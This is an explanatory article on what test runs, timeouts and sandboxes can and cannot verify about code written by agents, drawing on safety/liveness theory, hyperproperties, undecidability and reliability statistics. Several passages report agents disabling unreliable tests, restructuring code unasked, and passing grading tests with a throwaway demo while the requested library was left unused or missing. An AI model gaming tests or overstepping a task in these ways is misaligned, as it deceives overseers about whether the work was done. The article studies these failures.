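# What execution-based feedback cannot verify in code agents

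## How code agents use the results of running their code

A code agent uses a large language model to write and change software, and it can also run that software and read the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Execution-based feedback is the information that the agent, or the process that trains its model, gets from these runs, such as test results, error messages, printed output, and time and memory use. Agents typically write a change, run some tests, fix what fails, and treat the work as done when those tests pass.

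Running the code catches many mistakes, but each run tests only one set of inputs on one machine. People usually want software to finish on every input, keep responding, resist attack, and stay within its time and memory limits. It should also work correctly whatever order its threads (strands of one program that run side by side) take their steps in. A passing run provides more evidence for some of these properties than for others, and almost none for a few.

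### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent works. An ordinary program, called the harness, sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, including a shell, which runs commands on the computer. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request to run something. If it produces a request, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the text so far, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message without a request, possibly after hundreds of requests.

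Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps for the instruction "fix the failing tests": run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

This loop doesn't require an agent to test anything. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work on an ordinary request stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. Some harnesses are stricter. The minimal agent in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) may submit only if its latest run ended with exit code 0, the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends without an error. This check is weak, since a script that prints a wrong answer and then ends normally also returns 0. The study grades the submitted function separately.

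In Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, formatting, build and test checks run automatically before an agent can open a pull request (a proposed change for people to review), and any failure blocks it. A second language model then compares the change with the original instruction, because some agents had started to restructure code unasked or disable unreliable tests. This model rejects about a quarter of sessions. Spotify still ranks changes that pass the automated checks but are functionally wrong as the most serious failure, because reviewers have trouble spotting one among thousands of changes.

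### What a sandbox reports

Agents usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and often network access. *MuninAI* (2026), a framework for research groups, cuts off the network, leaves one scratch directory writable, and caps memory, the number of processes and clock time. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a system that produces tests for training, the operating system kills any process that exceeds its limits. The sandbox also records crash signals, such as the one sent when a program accesses memory that isn't its own. The limits have to come from outside the model. OpenAI's *Local shell* warns developers that the timeout a model supplies is only a hint and that they should enforce their own.

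The agent receives little of this information. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild filmed scenes as simulations, lists what its shell returns: standard output, execution errors, exit status and timeout information. Commands time out after 120 seconds unless the agent sets another limit. Anthropic's documentation gives similar defaults for Claude Code, with a time limit of two minutes, or up to ten on request, and 30,000 characters of output read back. Neither list includes memory use. On Linux, a user can cap the memory of Claude Code's commands, but when the operating system kills a command for exceeding the cap, the result does not mention the cap, so the agent has to work out why the command was killed.

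| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Whether the program ended without signalling an error | Whether its answer was right |
| Assertion results | Whether each stated condition held in this run | Any behaviour that no assertion mentions |
| Output and error text | What the program printed, often shortened | Internal states it did not print |
| Time and memory, where measured | The cost of this run on this machine | The cost on larger inputs or after weeks of running |
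| Timeout | That the program was still running at the limit | Whether it would ever have finished |

### Oracles and hidden tests

Code can run and still be wrong, so checking it requires something that compares the run with what should have happened. Software testers call this an oracle. It may be an assertion, which is a line in a test that raises an error unless a stated condition holds, or it may be the output of a trusted reference program. Most tests that agents run are functional tests, which check whether the requested behaviour is present.

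It matters who writes the tests, because an agent's own tests can miss the same cases as its patch. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks the empty list fixes the ordinary case, tests only that case, and sees the test pass even though the patch is wrong. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, since they can all miss the empty list.

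Benchmarks grade with tests that the agent cannot see. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real projects, these include tests that failed on the old code and must pass after the agent's change, as well as tests that already passed and must still pass.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, found that an agent's own tests barely predict whether its code will pass the hidden tests. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the previous stage had failed, the hidden-test pass rate for stages with passing self-tests dropped to 24.5%. Compilation errors explain part of the gap. In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests did not compile against the agent's code, often because of a missing name or a wrong parameter type.

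Giving the agent good tests does not remove the problem. *SpecBench* (2026) provides visible tests that check each feature separately and withholds tests that combine features, such as a database query that joins, filters and groups at once. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but models scored lower on the hidden tests, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex.

### Revision, selection and reward

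Code agents use execution results in three ways. The most familiar is revision, where an agent changes its code after a test fails. Tao and colleagues had one agent write a test without seeing the repair, and a second agent write the repair without being allowed to change the test. If the repair failed, the second agent saw the output and could try up to five more times. It stopped as soon as the test passed. The repairing agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without a test, 57.3% with tests from the same underlying model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. Feedback from poor tests was therefore worse than no feedback. Training both agents for their roles raised the figure to 72.6%, though some of that gain comes from extra computation.

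There is also a limit that good engineering does not shift. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*, treat each round of revision as a guess at the best pair of code and tests. They split the value of a pair into a part that runs can reveal (does this code pass these tests here?) and a part that runs cannot (do the code and tests match what the user meant?). Divided by the number of rounds *T*, their bound on the expected shortfall from the best solution becomes

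β√(*C*·γ / *T*) + Δ

Here γ is the most information that *T* rounds of feedback can supply, and β and *C* do not depend on the number of rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the first term shrinks, but Δ, the loss from ambiguity in the task description, stays the same.

The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, including that rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, but the experimental results are consistent with its conclusion. Ten rounds of feedback from self-written tests raised Qwen3-235B's success rate by 47 percentage points, to 72%, on LeetCode puzzles, which come with worked examples of input and output. Ten rounds made no measurable difference on BigCodeBench-Hard, where the descriptions lack such examples. Two other models used the feedback less effectively.

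An agent can also attempt a task several times, and test results can help choose among the attempts. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified for DeepSWE, an open agent from July 2025. A single attempt solved 42.2% of tasks. With sixteen attempts, at least one was correct for 71.0% of tasks. A selector that combined generated tests with a model's reading of each attempt picked a correct one for 59.0% of tasks, so for 12% of tasks it chose an incorrect attempt even though a correct one was available.

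The last use is in training, where reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call unit-test rewards a standard recipe for code. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing the reward on execution wherever an oracle exists. DeepSWE's reward was 1 if every selected test passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

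A wrong answer, a crash and a timeout all receive the same reward of 0 under that rule. The official grader allows thirty minutes, but Jain uses a shorter limit, accepting a few false timeouts in exchange for a roughly sixfold saving. An agent can also pass the tests by accident, and the reward then reinforces the behavior that led to it. Li and colleagues found that giving partial credit for the share of tests passed did not reliably improve the final model.

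### A loop that passes its tests

Suppose the task is to count the boxes needed to pack *n* items, two to a box, and an agent writes this in Python:

```python
def boxes(n):
    i = 0
    count = 0
    while i != n:
        i += 2
        count += 1
    return count
```

The loop `while i != n` starts at i = 0, adds 2 each time, and stops only when i equals n. Tests with n = 2, 4 and 10 correctly return 1, 2 and 5. With n = 7, i takes the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and skips 7. Python's integers have no upper limit, so i keeps growing and the loop never stops. Changing `!=` to `<` fixes this, and a short proof shows that the corrected loop stops for every n.

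If the agent did try n = 7, it would see a timeout, and if it then reread the seven lines of code, it would probably find the mistake. But the timeout establishes only that the program was still running at the time limit. A correct program that needs three minutes would also time out under a two-minute limit. Claude Code accordingly reports only that the command "did not complete within its 120s timeout", and the harness then normally lets the command continue in the background.

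The time limit is a practical choice. *PROBE* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, sets it at three times the longest test run of the slowest reference solution, so that infinite loops and extremely slow programs don't stall the evaluation.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) took programs that had passed the smaller tests but then hit a time or memory limit, and reran them with 100 times as much time. Between 16% and 40% now passed every test, so they were correct but slow. Rerunning could not settle whether the programs that still hit a limit were correct, so the researchers used language models as judges and checked by hand where the judges disagreed. Over both stages, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original failures as incorrect programs whose bugs the limit had masked. A longer time limit settles some cases, but it cannot show whether a program still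 running at the end would have finished later.

### Checks nobody wrote and checks no runs can perform

Nobody wrote a test for n = 7, though it would take one line and the faulty function would fail it. Nobody tested the empty list either. *Building to the Test* (2026) reports a stranger case, in which researchers asked agents for a software library and let them use the grading tests as they worked. The agents passed the tests with a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing. A check that the demo called the library would have exposed this. Better tests close such gaps, provided somebody thinks of the behaviour to test.

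No finite set of runs can establish whether the function stops for *every* n. After the repair, tests with n = 7, 8 and 9 pass, but even if a million more pass, infinitely many values remain untried. A run that hasn't stopped yet doesn't show that the function fails to stop, because it might stop later. The requirement that a program eventually stops is a liveness property, which no finite run can refute, whereas a single bad run can refute a safety property. Determining whether the function always stops requires reasoning about the code.

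A test with a sensible time limit can check whether a program hangs on a particular input, such as 7, so if users encounter that hang after release, a test could have caught it earlier. But tests cannot show that the program never hangs, even if they could have caught every hang that users ever report.

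## What a finite number of runs can and cannot establish

For nearly all software requirements, catching a fault is easier than ruling it out, though the difference is greater for some requirements than for others. A single run can expose a deadlock, but exposing a leaked password may require comparing two runs, and some failures would never show up in any finite number of runs. Computer scientists have classified requirements this way since the 1970s.

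### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the two basic categories of program properties, safety and liveness. Robert Floyd had already worked out how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). As Lamport later recalled, few multiprocess programs were supposed to stop, so both ideas needed broadening. Partial correctness became safety, the requirement that something will not happen, and termination became liveness, the requirement that something must happen. "Safety" in this sense has little to do with harm, and a program that does nothing has most safety properties.

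*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defined the two ideas formally. It describes one run of a program by its trace, the sequence of states the program passes through. Every trace is infinite, because if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set.

A property *P* is a safety property if every unacceptable trace goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it:

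if *σ* ∉ *P*, then for some *i*, *σᵢβ* ∉ *P* for every *β*

Here *σ* is a trace, *σᵢ* is its first *i* states, and *β* is any infinite continuation. For a liveness property, by contrast, no finite beginning *α* is beyond repair:

for every finite *α*, there is some *β* such that *αβ* ∈ *P*

Under these definitions, freedom from deadlock is a safety property, even though it sounds like a guarantee of progress. A deadlock, a state in which threads wait for each other and none can proceed, happens at a definite moment. "Finishes within 10 seconds" is also a safety property if the state includes a clock, because if the program is still running when the clock passes 10 seconds, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

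Without the 10-second limit, "finishes" is a liveness property, one that no finite run can refute, because a program that has run for a year may still finish the next day. Starvation-freedom, the requirement that a waiting thread always eventually gets its turn, is also a liveness property. A sandbox with a time limit replaces the requirement that a program finishes with the stricter requirement that it finishes within the limit, which a run can refute. A timeout therefore doesn't show that the program would never finish.

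Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property *P*, the safety part contains every trace whose finite beginnings can all be extended to a trace in *P*. The liveness part contains *P* itself plus every trace outside the safety part, so the only traces in both parts are those in *P*. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If no continuation is in *P*, then all of them are outside the safety part and therefore in the liveness part.

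Total correctness, for instance, combines partial correctness, a safety property, with termination, a liveness property. The faulty `boxes` function from the previous section is partially correct for every n, because it correctly returns n/2 when n is even and not negative, and otherwise never returns. Its only bug is this failure to terminate, so a test that only compared returned values with expected ones could never fail on it.

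### Refuting and confirming

One run that violates a safety property refutes it, provided the oracle detects the violation, and the oracle may not detect much. A deadlock in a sandbox, for example, usually looks like any other timeout unless something also records what each thread is waiting for.

Confirming a safety property is much harder. If a program has one thread, makes no random choices and stops, one run shows what it does on that input in that environment. With several threads, the same input can produce a different trace for each interleaving (the order in which the threads take their steps), and the number of interleavings grows very fast with the number of threads and steps. A server that should run for years is even harder to check, because an hour without a violation doesn't guarantee that there will be none in the next hour.

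Termination works almost the other way round. A run can confirm that a program terminates on a given input, but it usually can't show that the program will run forever. If a deterministic program returns to exactly the same complete state, it must repeat itself forever, but the trace alone doesn't show that the program is deterministic. Nor would this help with `boxes(7)`, where the state never repeats because `i` never takes the same value twice.

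Finite runs can establish less about starvation-freedom than about termination, because starvation-freedom requires its "good thing" to keep happening. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider (2018) consider a program that monitors a run and must report the outcome once it is certain. If the requirement is that some event occurs infinitely often, the program can never report an outcome, because after any finite period of monitoring the event might stop occurring or might keep recurring.

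Proofs get around this by reasoning about steps instead of runs. According to *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986), safety and liveness properties call for different kinds of argument. A safety proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. In Lamport's example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, and a consumer takes them out. To prove that the producer never overfills the buffer, Lamport shows that the number of messages starts between 0 and *b* and that no step by either process can take it outside that range, which covers every interleaving without listing them. A liveness proof needs a ranking function, a quantity that cannot go on decreasing forever, such as the distance left between `i` and `n` in the repaired loop.

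### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements make no sense for a single trace. Suppose all passwords have five lower-case letters, and an agent writes this check:

```python
def check(guess, secret):
    for i in range(5):
        if guess[i] != secret[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

A function that compares a guess to a secret word one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter would pass any functional test, because it always returns the right answer. For the guess "mango", it makes two comparisons if the secret is "melon" and one if the secret is "tiger". Both runs return False, and neither looks wrong on its own, but an attacker can tell from the difference in time whether the first letter was right.

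An attacker can try up to 26 letters in the first position, keep the one that takes longest to check, and move on to the second. That takes at most 26 × 5 = 130 different guesses, compared with up to 11,881,376 for someone who learns only whether each guess is right. Real timings are noisy, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess many times, but the total is still far smaller.

The classic rule against such leaks is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2023) explains the rule as follows: whatever a user with access to secrets does, an observer without access must see exactly what they would have seen if that user had done nothing. Applied strictly, this would forbid any password check, since even "wrong password" reveals something about the secret. A workable version allows a run to reveal only the yes-or-no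 answer, so any two runs with the same guess and the same answer must take the same time.

This requirement is a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of traces and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A program satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all its traces is one of the permitted sets. The extra level matters because nobody can judge the two-comparison run above without knowing what else the program does. The run is harmless if every wrong guess takes two comparisons, but a leak if some take one.

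Two runs are enough to refute the password requirement, so a better test would catch this bug. Clarkson and Schneider describe a general way to build one, which is to run the program alongside a copy of itself and treat the pair as a single program. The requirement on two runs then becomes an ordinary safety property of the combined program. Here a test would give both copies the same guess and different secrets, and fail if they returned the same answer after different numbers of comparisons. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same construction, with *k* copies, works for every hyperproperty whose violations always show up in at most *k* traces.

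Passing such tests does not confirm the requirement unless they cover every guess with every pair of secrets, which is more than 10²¹ combinations even for five letters. A stricter rule, that the loop always makes all five comparisons before returning, is easier to check. If the loop follows this rule, the number of comparisons cannot depend on the secret, and a reader can see from the code that it does follow it. Whether each comparison takes equally long depends on the language and the processor. The rule is a safety property of single traces, so one run can show that the code breaks it.

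Average response time is also a hyperproperty when the average covers all executions, because whether one execution is acceptable depends on the others. Suppose 99 executions respond in about half a second and one takes 20 seconds. The average is about 0.7 seconds, so the system meets a target of 1 second despite the slow execution. If most of the other 99 took 2 seconds, the system would miss the target. The rule "every execution averages under 1 second" is a trace property, and the slow execution violates it however fast the others are.

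No finite set of runs can refute with certainty a requirement that the average response time across all executions be at most a second, because enough fast executions could offset the slow ones observed. Engineers can still estimate the average from a representative sample, which is usually enough. If they need a guarantee, they can require every response to arrive within a second, which replaces the hyperproperty with a stricter safety property.

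Other requirements have the form "for every run, there is another run such that...". One example is linearizability, which requires that threads using a shared data structure at the same time get results they could also have got by taking turns. Bonakdarpour and colleagues prove that observed runs alone can neither refute nor confirm most requirements of this form. If a concurrent run has no match so far, the matching run may exist but not have come up yet, and even if every run so far has a match, the next one may not. They address this by adding information that runs don't provide, such as a specification of the data structure or a model extracted from the code. A tester who knows exactly how the structure should behave when threads take turns can work out the permitted results and recognise a bad run.

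### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The limits so far apply to an observer who sees only runs. An agent can also read the code, which contains far more information than any set of traces, but reading has limits too.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops on that input. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the standard argument. Suppose a program D could always decide this. Then one could write a program G that takes any program's identifying number, uses D to find out whether that program stops when given its own number, and then loops forever if D's result is "stops" and stops if the result is "loops". When G runs on its own number, D's result is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

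If a program stops, its run is finite evidence that it does, and anyone can replay it. But *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) states formally that no kind of mechanically checkable evidence exists for every program that never stops and for no program that stops. Some programs that never stop do have such evidence. For example, a few lines of arithmetic prove that `boxes(7)` runs forever.

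Rice's theorem (1953) extends the undecidability of termination to every property that depends only on what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. No program can decide such a property for every program. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), which tests language models on termination questions, also lists program equivalence, memory safety and whether a program can ever reach a given line as undecidable.

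Pérez-Acle applies this to an assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve them. The gatekeeper can read the code and has unlimited time. Suppose the rule is that a program must never perform some forbidden action. For any puzzle a computer can search, the assistant could write a program that searches for a solution and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. That program obeys the rule exactly when the puzzle has no solution. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, so approving it would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The program never performed the forbidden action in tests ranging from ten steps to a million.

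If a rule forbids an action, a gatekeeper can eventually catch every violator by running it, but no method can approve exactly the programs that comply. If a rule requires every request to eventually get an answer, no method can reliably identify all the violators or all the compliant programs. The same is true of confidentiality as Pérez-Acle defines it, which requires a program to publish the same sequence of outputs whatever the secret is, regardless of timing. If one run has published three items and the other only two, the second may still publish a third. The password check was easier to refute because its timing leaked information.

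A more capable model does not remove this limit. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a model proposes inputs, a checker tries each one, and the loop stops after a computable number of attempts. If the loop finds a failing input, the program is faulty. A better model finds more failures within the same budget. But for any undecidable class of faults, concluding that a program has no failures because the loop found none will be wrong for infinitely many programs, whichever model proposes the inputs.

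These theorems rule out a single method that works for *every* program, but people often read too much into them. They leave open how many useful programs some method can handle. For many programs, termination provers automatically find proofs like the one for the repaired `boxes` loop. Pérez-Acle's own simulations, on 2.2 million random programs, showed that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs and is not typical. An agent can also write code that is easy to analyse, though the gatekeeper in the theorem cannot require it to.

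The theorems also don't apply where there are finitely many cases and each one ends. A function of one 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, which a computer can try in about 72 minutes at a million runs a second. If the function is deterministic, always stops and has a reliable oracle, testing every input is as good as a proof for the machine and language version it ran on. Testing a function of two such numbers at the same rate would take over 580,000 years.

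A time limit also makes a question decidable, since running a program for *T* steps shows whether it breaks a rule in those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must spend about *T* steps on some programs. That is practical for ten seconds of running time, but not for a server that should stay up for a year.

### What a thousand clean runs are worth

When exhaustive testing is out of reach, clean runs can still support a claim about how often a program fails. Suppose each run independently fails with probability *p*. The chance that *n* runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean runs, at the usual 95% level, is the *p* for which this chance equals 5%:

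(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −2.996. A thousand clean runs therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a thousand clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces this "rule of three" to papers from 1981 and 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and advises using it for more than 30 cases. At 30 clean runs, the rule gives a bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

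Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on the use. For a script that someone runs once a week, it probably is. A function that handles a million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still be within the bound.

The same formula gives the number of reruns needed after fixing an intermittent bug, as many threading bugs are. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard, And, If So, What Can You Do About It?* (2017) gives the example of a test that fails 10% of the time. Five runs have only a 41% chance of showing the failure, so an agent that sees five passes has learned little about whether its fix worked. If the bug still occurs at its old rate, it takes 44 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 1%. For a test that failed once in a thousand runs, the number rises to about 4,600.

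Higher-stakes software needs more test runs. The target for the computer system that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99% confidence that the system meets this target requires between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands under the classical method. The formula above gives about 46,000.

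All of this depends on three conditions that an agent's usual tests don't meet. The inputs must be drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the program, the draws must be independent, and the oracle must detect every failure. Twenty tests written by a model are not a random sample of those situations. Running the same twenty deterministic tests fifty times produces a thousand passes but no more information than the first twenty. To get the 0.3% bound, the agent would need about a thousand randomly sampled records of real user requests and a reliable way to check each answer.

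### When an attacker picks the inputs

Even if all three conditions hold, the bound also fails to carry over to security, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose a program misbehaves on exactly one 64-bit number. A random test has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of finding that number, so the program will pass practically any amount of random testing, and testers will correctly conclude that its failure rate on random inputs is low. But an attacker who has read the source code can enter the number on the first try.

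Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs in search of failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using the results to estimate the chance that an attacker would discover a vulnerability that the tester missed. The estimate applies only to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. It does not cover an attacker with a better method, which in 2026 can mean a newer model.

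Even without an attacker, test inputs may differ from the inputs a program receives in ordinary use. *STADS* (2018), which develops the statistics behind such estimates, notes that a fuzzer might not generate typical inputs at all. A low failure rate on either kind of input would then be weak evidence about the other.

### Very low failure rates

Aircraft and reactors need failure rates too low to verify by testing in any practical amount of time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA calculated how long testing would take for a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. A single copy of the system would be expected to run for 1,141,550 years before it failed. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would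 be expected after 114 years. A proper test would take longer, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

The rule of three gives a similar result. A flight-control program that handles 10 inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so the requirement allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure, which would take one copy running in real time 3.4 million years.

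Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs. They fitted a curve to data from six programs. For one of them, the curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

The other is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority output. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, independently, two of them would fail together on only about 3 in a trillion. But confirming that independence would take tests as long as the ones this approach was meant to avoid. Knight and Leveson were able to check it in an experiment, where 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independent versions would have. An agent's patch and the tests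 it writes can similarly share a mistake, as with the empty list that both overlooked.

Butler and Finelli's conclusion assumes that tests run at about the speed of real use. They calculate that a system with one input a month, testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Much of the software that agents write can run faster than real time on many machines. With 10,000 copies at a thousand times normal speed, the 114 years would become about six weeks, if somebody could supply realistic inputs and check every answer at that pace. Hamlet and Voas, whom *STADS* quotes, were more pessimistic and expected everything beyond about 10⁸ failure-free runs to stay untestable. Computing power has made that number look low for small, fast functions, but it has done less to supply realistic inputs and trustworthy oracles, which agents usually lack.

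### What runs can settle

The table assumes that an oracle recognises any bad behaviour in the runs it sees.

| Property | Can one run refute it? | Can passing runs confirm it? | What could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never returns a wrong answer (safety) | Yes | Only if they cover every input and every interleaving | Exhaustive tests on a small input range, or a proof with an invariant |
| Finishes within 10 seconds (safety) | Yes | Only for the inputs and conditions tried | A proven limit on the number of steps, plus a worst-case time per step |
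| Never deadlocks (safety) | Yes, if it reaches the deadlock | Only if they cover every input and every interleaving | A model checker, which explores all reachable states, or a proof |
| Eventually stops, with no time limit (liveness) | No | Only for the inputs tried, if the program is deterministic | A termination proof |
| Never starves a waiting thread (liveness) | No | No | A proof that assumes a fair scheduler, or a model checker on a finite model |
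| Running time reveals nothing about a password beyond the answer (hyperproperty) | No, but two runs can | Only if they cover every guess with every pair of secrets | A proof about two copies of the program, or code whose running time provably never depends on the secret |
| Average response time over all executions is under 1 second (hyperproperty) | No, and no finite set of runs can | No, but a representative sample gives an estimate | A proven limit of under 1 second on every response, which is stricter |
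| Threads get only results they could have got by taking turns (hyperproperty) | Not from runs alone, but yes with a specification of the correct results | No | A proof, or a model checker on a finite model |
| Fails on at most 0.3% of typical inputs (statistical) | No | At the 95% level, after about 1,000 independent runs on typical inputs | Exhaustive tests, or a proof that it never fails |

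## Termination provers and language models on programs that may never stop

Termination provers automatically search for a proof that a program stops on every input. Most also search for a proof that the program can run forever. Since termination is undecidable, no prover succeeds on every program. The practical questions are how many programs a prover can handle and whether a language model does as well just by reading the code.

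### Ranking functions

The repaired loop in `boxes` starts with `i` at 0 and runs while `i` is less than `n`:

```python
while i < n:
    i += 2
    count += 1
```

To prove that this loop stops, a prover looks for a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state of the program. As Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, every iteration that takes the program from state *s* to state *s′* must satisfy

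*f*(*s*) ≥ 0 and *f*(*s*) > *f*(*s′*)

The number is never negative when an iteration starts, and every iteration lowers it. A whole number can't keep falling without eventually dropping below zero, so the loop must stop. This wouldn't work with fractions, because the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ... keeps falling without ever dropping below zero.

For `boxes`, the function *f* = *n* − *i* works. An iteration starts only if `i` is less than `n`, so *f* is at least 1 when it starts. Each iteration adds 2 to `i`, which lowers *f* by 2. With n = 7, *f* takes the values 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, and the loop stops at −1. The argument doesn't depend on the value of `n`, so it covers every integer. If the loop runs while `i != n` instead, the argument fails, because with n = 7 another iteration starts when *f* is −1.

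The proof also relies on Python's integers having no upper limit. In C, an unsigned 32-bit integer wraps around to 0 after 4,294,967,295. If `n` is that number, `i` reaches 4,294,967,294, which is less than `n`, and adding 2 wraps it to 0. The repaired loop then runs forever on this one input and stops on all the others, so a random test would almost certainly miss it. Li, Hu and colleagues leave overflow out of their termination arguments and expect a separate check to handle it.

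Every deterministic program that stops has a ranking function: the number of iterations left. It is hard to find a formula for a ranking function that a tool can check. Many provers start from a template such as *ax* + *by* + *c* and use a constraint solver to find suitable values for *a*, *b* and *c*.

### Loops that need several ranking functions

For some loops, no formula of that form works. Li, Hu and colleagues give this example in C:

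```c
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If `y` starts negative, `x` grows before it shrinks. From x = 2 and y = −3, `x` goes through 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2. Each iteration lowers *ax* + *by* + *c* by *ay* − *b*. If *a* is not zero, some value of `y` makes that amount zero or negative, so the formula doesn't always fall. If *a* is zero and *b* is negative, the formula always falls, but it drops below zero for large `y` even if `x` is still positive and the loop is running.

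The solution is a multiphase ranking function, which here uses two functions in turn, `-y` and then `x`. While `y` is zero or negative, each iteration lowers `-y` by 1. Once `y` is positive, it stays positive, and each iteration lowers `x`. Neither phase can last forever, so the loop stops.

Proving that nested loops terminate often requires a lexicographic ranking function, which works like a countdown timer. When the timer goes from 2:00 to 1:59, the seconds jump from 0 to 59, but the minutes drop, which can happen only a limited number of times. Likewise, an inner loop may restart as long as the outer loop has moved closer to its end.

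### Proving that a program never stops

A prover that fails to find a ranking function has not shown that the program runs forever. To show that, it can look for a set of states that the program can enter and then never leave.

For the original `boxes` loop, which runs while `i != n`, one such set contains every state in which `i` is even and `n` is odd. A call to `boxes(7)` starts in this set because `i` starts at 0. An even number never equals an odd one, so the loop continues, and adding 2 keeps `i` even. The program therefore stays in the set forever, as it does for every odd `n`.

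If a program's next step can vary, for example with the input it reads, each state in the set needs only one possible step that stays in the set. This proves that the program *can* run forever, which is what people usually mean by non-terminating.

A prover can output its argument as a witness that another tool can check. A typical witness is a graph of program lines that leads into a loop and back to the loop's start, with conditions such as "x is even" attached. The checker compares the graph with the code and accepts it only if the program can follow that path forever.

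### UAutomizer, PROTON and AProVE

Every year, the International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) runs verification tools on a common set of programs whose correct answers the organisers know. PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE took the top three places for termination in both 2025 and 2026.

UAutomizer treats a program as the set of all paths through its statements. It picks a cycle, proves that the program can't repeat it forever, and uses automata to look for cycles that its proofs don't yet cover. If none are left, the program terminates.

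PROTON first tries to prove non-termination, using a model checker with a limited search depth to look for loop states that recur. If it finds none, it falls back on what *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* calls "high-confidence termination checks". This wording suggests that some of PROTON's "terminates" verdicts are well short of proofs.

AProVE translates C programs into simpler ones that work only on integers, then applies specialised tools to them. One of these tools, LoAT, looks for non-termination and is described in *Proving Non-Termination and Lower Runtime Bounds with LoAT (System Description)* (2022). But AProVE's main focus is still proving that programs terminate, according to *AProVE* (2023).

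All three can also return "unknown", which means only that the tool exhausted its methods, time or memory, and is not evidence about the program. On one loop in the tests by Li, Hu and colleagues, AProVE timed out and UAutomizer ran out of memory, even though the loop terminates, with the ranking function *N* − *x* + 4 − 4*z*. An agent should treat "unknown" as a missing result, neither a pass nor a failure.

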